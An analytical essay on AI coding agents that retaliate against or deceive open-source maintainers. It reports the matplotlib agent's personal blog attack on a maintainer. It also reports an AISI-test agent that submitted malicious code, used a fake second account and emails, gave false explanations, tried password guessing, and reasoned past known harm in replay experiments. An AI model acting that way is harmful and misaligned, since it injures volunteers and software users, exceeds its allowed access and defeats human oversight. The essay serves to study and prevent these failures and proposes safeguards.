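Maintainers will regularly refuse pull requests from an agent that works on other people's projects. Contributors rarely protest, even when maintainers label their work slop. But in February 2026 an agent published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, another agent invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code.

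### From stopping to deceiving

Suppose a maintainer closes Ana Ruiz's leap-day pull request with the comment "Not planned." Ana and ExampleAgent could respond in any of these ways, listed roughly from harmless to most harmful.

| Response | Within norms? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | The maintainers decide what enters their project |
| Ask once for a reason | Yes | One question takes a minute to answer, and they can ignore it |
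| Revise and resubmit when invited | Yes | A maintainer has agreed to another review |
| Keep a fork | Yes | The licence lets anyone change the code and share it |
| Reopen or resubmit unasked | No | The maintainers have to make the same decision again |
| Resubmit under another account | No | Reviewers don't know that the project has already refused the change |
| Attack the maintainer | No | A volunteer suffers for doing a routine job |
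| Deceive | No | Maintainers may accept something they would have refused |

The norm breaks when someone reopens the pull request unasked, because everything above that in the table leaves the maintainers' decision in place.

A fork is a copy of a project that is maintained separately from the original. Ana's clinic can run the fixed library from her fork the same day, so she has little reason to keep pressing the maintainers. A fork causes trouble only if users could mistake it for the official library or the agent advertises it in the project's own threads.

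Ana should check the contribution guide first and then ask for the reason herself, as she would when asking for permission. If nobody replies, she should not pursue it further. A bot's closing message such as "reopen this once you've added a test" is an invitation to reopen the contribution once that is done. If a maintainer only mentioned a fault, fixing it isn't enough reason to reopen, because the maintainer may not want the change even without the fault.

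Using another account does more damage than reopening, because it also gets around bans and caps on open pull requests.

People can still criticise a project in public. Ana could write under her own name that she thinks the project's AI policy is a mistake, but she would go too far if she speculated about the maintainer's character. Such speculation is worse when it comes from an agent, because an agent can research a person and publish an accusation within minutes, and the target may not know who is behind it.

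Deception comes last because maintainers can't guard against deception they don't know about. They can ignore a rude post, but if they trust a fake endorsement and merge bad code, it may harm everyone who installs the library.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The matplotlib dispute began with issue 31130, a proposal for a small performance improvement that carried the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened pull request 31132 from the account crabby-rathbun. It proposed replacing one function from NumPy, a numerical library, with a faster combination of two operations wherever this was safe (crabby-rathbun, 2026). In benchmarks already in the issue, the replacement cut the time per call from 36.47 to 27.67 microseconds in one case and from 20.63 to 13.18 in another.

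Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the agent's pull request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the issue was open only to human contributors. According to the essay *When Bots Byte Back*, matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions. The project had reserved the issue for newcomers, so improving the patch would not have changed the decision.

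The account replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh, dated 11 February. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and its claim that nothing had been wrong with the code. The post also accused him of gatekeeping. According to *When Bots Byte Back*, the agent had looked into his coding history and personal information, and the post speculated about his psychology, blaming the refusal on insecurity and ego.

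Shambaugh had rejected the patch under a project rule that the agent could have read beforehand. The post correctly stated that bad code wasn't the reason, but it presented his decision as one man's prejudice.

In the pull request thread, Shambaugh called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed". He wrote that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how this unusual situation developed. He said the right first step would have been to comment and ask why the PR was closed. Another maintainer had already explained in the thread why the project reserves some issues. Shambaugh also asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy, which the maintainers were still discussing and expected to change as AI improved.

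Matt mentions in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent later apologised. It had also kept posting about the dispute. An apology in the thread doesn't reach everyone who has read the accusation, and Shambaugh worried about readers who would never see the thread. He wrote that a person who searched for his name might be confused but could ask him or look up the discussion. He was less sure what another AI agent would do with the post.

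Ars Technica, a technology news site, published a story about the incident that included quotes from Shambaugh he had never said. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters had asked an AI tool to collect quotes from his blog, which blocks such tools, and that the tool made some up. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes and withdrew the article. After spending a few minutes on a routine closure, Shambaugh had to correct two separate accounts of himself.

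### How far the agent acted alone

The public record shows what the account posted, but not who decided to write the attack. Shambaugh noted in the thread at the time that a person might have directed the post, the agent might have produced it alone, or something in between might have happened.

The operator later came forward anonymously and, by Shambaugh's account, described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open source scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that none of their personal data could leak. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

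These arrangements protected the operator but not the people the agent dealt with. Splitting the work between companies also made it less likely that any of them would notice a problem.

Willison thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded to the closure by linking to its own post. Matt thought a comment under Shambaugh's account looked like it came from a real autonomous bot, but mentioned a growing worry that people were pretending to be bots. 404 Media was more sceptical about such agents in general, because people had passed off a lot of their own activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as AI behaviour.

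The agent plausibly wrote and published the attack without anyone asking for it. But much of the evidence about supervision comes from an anonymous operator, who would have had a reason to blame the agent if they had ordered the post themselves.

Whether a person ordered the attack or the agent chose it matters for engineers. If a person ordered it, a better-behaved model might have refused to write it, but the person could have written it without a model. Limits on what the agent could publish would have prevented the harm if the agent chose to attack. The distinction matters less for accountability, since the operator either ordered the attack or gave an agent a public blog and didn't stop it. Shambaugh told the agent that responsibility for its conduct "rests on whoever deployed it".

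### Fake accounts in the AI Security Institute's test

The July incident happened during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had built simulated computer networks and asked agents to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people.

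| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

An action counts as unsanctioned here if it took place on the live internet, fell outside the task, and was aimed at real people or organisations. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

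After failing to break in by the permitted routes, that agent noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub. It wrongly concluded that the machine downloaded software from a particular project, and that a malicious change to the project would let the agent in. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork, whose developer had nothing to do with the test.

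*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that opened a pull request containing malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed it and warned the maintainer. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair." It changed the pull request to look harmless, said the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to merge. It also tried to put malicious code back in.

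The agent then joined the thread from a second account, claiming to be a myNetwork user who had independently reviewed the change and found it helpful. It had created both accounts. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer, and some of the emails included malicious downloads.

The maintainer closed the pull request, and AISI found no evidence that the agent had harmed anyone, though it came closer to doing so than this outcome suggests. According to SC Media, Demir told Reuters that he started to doubt his own judgement when both accounts disagreed with him. He was sure only after he ran the code in an isolated environment and evaluated it with Claude's help. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people staying alert.

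Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The agent kept applying pressure until it reached the run's text limit.

The other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions were less serious but not harmless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises Anthropic's reading of them. In six, the agent repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer it was running on. In another, it tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account.

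AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own test. In some runs, it had given the agents instructions for a different network, which prohibited the route they needed. Constantin reports Anthropic's view that this made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. An agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for other ways. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with the correct instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour.

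### Telling the model that its target was real

In August, AISI couldn't say whether the agent had understood that the people it was targeting were real. The agent had called them "personas" and at times, in its written reasoning, treated them as part of the exercise. If it had only been mistaken, telling it that they were real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). When an agent's run gets too long for the model to read all at once, the software replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added statements to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the response to every action, so nothing reached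 the real internet.

The researchers also asked the model directly whether the attack would hurt a real person and whether it was outside the task. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered yes to both questions. Even with 16, it continued the attack in every sample.

Adding an explicit prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", worked far better than the 16 statements alone, which only implied one. With both, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

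Five of the other six models in this experiment also attacked in cases where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack with weak arguments. For example, it would infer that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human developers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all the ones they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training models to complete tasks encourages it, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

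*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes another possible explanation from Anthropic, that the model has "momentum" because its notes and earlier actions imply that somebody has already approved its course. This fits XenoSpectrum's account of the two analyses, in which recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but models that had started almost never stopped. The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest that the best time to stop an agent is before it begins to argue with a refusal.

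The researchers then built 100 new simulated hacking scenarios to see whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
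| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops when an attack is too difficult may go ahead when the attack becomes easier.

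Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. The explanation matters to maintainers because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could behave worse on their projects.

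By contrast, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may act differently when it thinks the consequences are real, but it still went outside the task it was given.

### What the two cases have in common

| | matplotlib, February | AISI, July |
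|---|---|---|
| Task | Contribute to scientific software | Obtain data from a simulated network |
| Contribution | A small, genuine speed improvement | Malicious code |
| Who objected | A maintainer | An outside student, then the maintainer |
| Response | A public attack on the maintainer | False explanations and a fake supporter |
| What made it possible | Its own blog | New accounts and email |
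| Supervision | Operator left it running for six days after the post | Nobody was watching for this behaviour |

Both agents carried on after a person had objected, and both could do so because they had more access than their work required. An agent doesn't need a blog to fix a function in matplotlib. AISI's agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but they didn't need to be able to open accounts or send email to do that.

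Neither operator had a working check on what the agent did next. AISI had security staff monitoring its systems in general, but they didn't spot unusual traffic until 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity started.

The two cases also differ greatly. MJ Rathbun didn't hide that it was an agent, kept one identity and, as far as anyone has reported, never tried to get the code merged by deception. AISI's agent was attacking the project from its first submission, before anyone objected, so the July case is poor evidence of how an ordinary coding agent reacts when a maintainer closes a bug fix. It is better evidence of how readily a model can explain away a human objection when it has a difficult goal.

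### How far two cases can support general claims

Both incidents became well known because they were unusual, so they can't show how often agents behave this way. AISI's count of nine in 43 runs (21%) can't either, because the runs were hacking tasks with safeguards off. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Anthropic has searched its own records for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, all during hacking tests mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic already knew about all four and found no others as severe.

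This suggests that break-ins are rare in Anthropic's own testing and training. It is much weaker evidence about coding agents that customers run on GitHub, because the scan did not cover their conversations. A search for break-ins could also miss an agent that only insults or pesters a maintainer. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Even if agents rarely retaliate after a refusal, they open so many pull requests that attacks on maintainers could happen regularly. Suppose that strangers refuse one in a hundred of the 110 million pull requests that agents started in September 2026, and that one refused agent in 100,000 retaliates. That would mean 11 attacks a month. Both rates are invented, because no one has measured the real ones.

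These cases are more useful for identifying missing safeguards than for estimating how common such failures are. A single failure is enough to show that a safeguard was missing, and a designer can add it without knowing how often it will be needed. Preventing a contributing agent from opening new accounts or publishing articles about maintainers would also rarely interfere with legitimate work, because the agent has few honest reasons to do either.

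### Rules for a refused agent

An agent that contributes to other people's projects should follow five rules after a refusal:

1. Treat closure as final. End the task and record the refusal so that no later run picks the issue up again. Return only if a maintainer asks for another version.
2. Stay in the thread. Don't email the maintainer, comment on their other projects or contact their colleagues.
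3. Use one identity. Never open another account, and never ask another agent to support the change.
4. Publish nothing about individuals, and don't research them beyond what they have written about the contribution.
5. Tell the operator about the refusal, and do nothing more on that project until they have answered.

Some closures are mistakes, and under these rules a few good fixes would be lost if nobody could question a closure. Ana can still ask once for a reason. She can also use the project's private security channel if the refused patch fixes a vulnerability, or its code of conduct process if a maintainer has treated her badly. A person should decide whether to take any of these steps, because someone has to judge whether a complaint is fair and take responsibility for making it.

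Written instructions aren't enough to enforce the rules. Even a direct prohibition sometimes failed in AISI's replays, where the situation was much clearer than in most pull request disputes. So the operator should limit what the agent can do. Its GitHub credentials could limit it to working on its operator's copy of the repository and commenting on its own pull requests, and its network settings could block email and sign-up pages. An ordinary program, rather than the model, should detect when a pull request is closed and end the run.

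The instruction still helps, and its wording probably matters. If the agent's saved history records only that "the maintainer declined the change", the model has to work out what that implies. An instruction such as "Do not contact this project about issue 412 again" leaves less open to interpretation. The replays support this only indirectly, because they tested a hacking agent's summary rather than a coding agent's notes.

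Alarms should respond to an agent's actions without relying on its explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified. An attempt to create an account is easy to detect without interpretation, and so is a new comment on a pull request that a maintainer has closed.

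Maintainers can partly protect themselves by not treating praise from an unknown account as an independent review, particularly if the account appears just after someone has raised a concern. Demir was also right, when two commenters disagreed with him, to go back to the code and test it where it could do no damage.

### The operator's part

Rules like these work only if people can find the agent's operator. In principle, matplotlib's maintainers could hold MJ Rathbun's operator responsible, but while that person was anonymous, all the maintainers could do was ban the account. The operator's name and contact details should therefore be on the agent's profile and in its pull requests. A project that accepts autonomous contributions can require this before it reviews any.

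AISI is a better example of what to do after something goes wrong. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the malicious pull request, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and notified the people the agents had contacted. A week later it published a report that described its own mistakes. Willison (2026), writing about the report, said the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". That wording puts the responsibility on the operator, even though nobody at AISI intended or ordered an attack.

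The institute has also changed how it tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard there. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task is possible by the intended route. Such checks are relevant to coding agents too. An operator who tells an agent to get a certain number of pull requests merged into other people's projects has set a goal the agent may be unable to reach honestly, because the maintainers decide what to merge. If the task is instead to "prepare a fix and offer it once", the agent can finish it even if the maintainers refuse.

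Operators also need to be available while the agent runs. The activity AISI found began on a Saturday, and its staff noticed it the following Tuesday. If nobody will read an agent's alerts over the weekend, the operator should turn the agent off on Friday.
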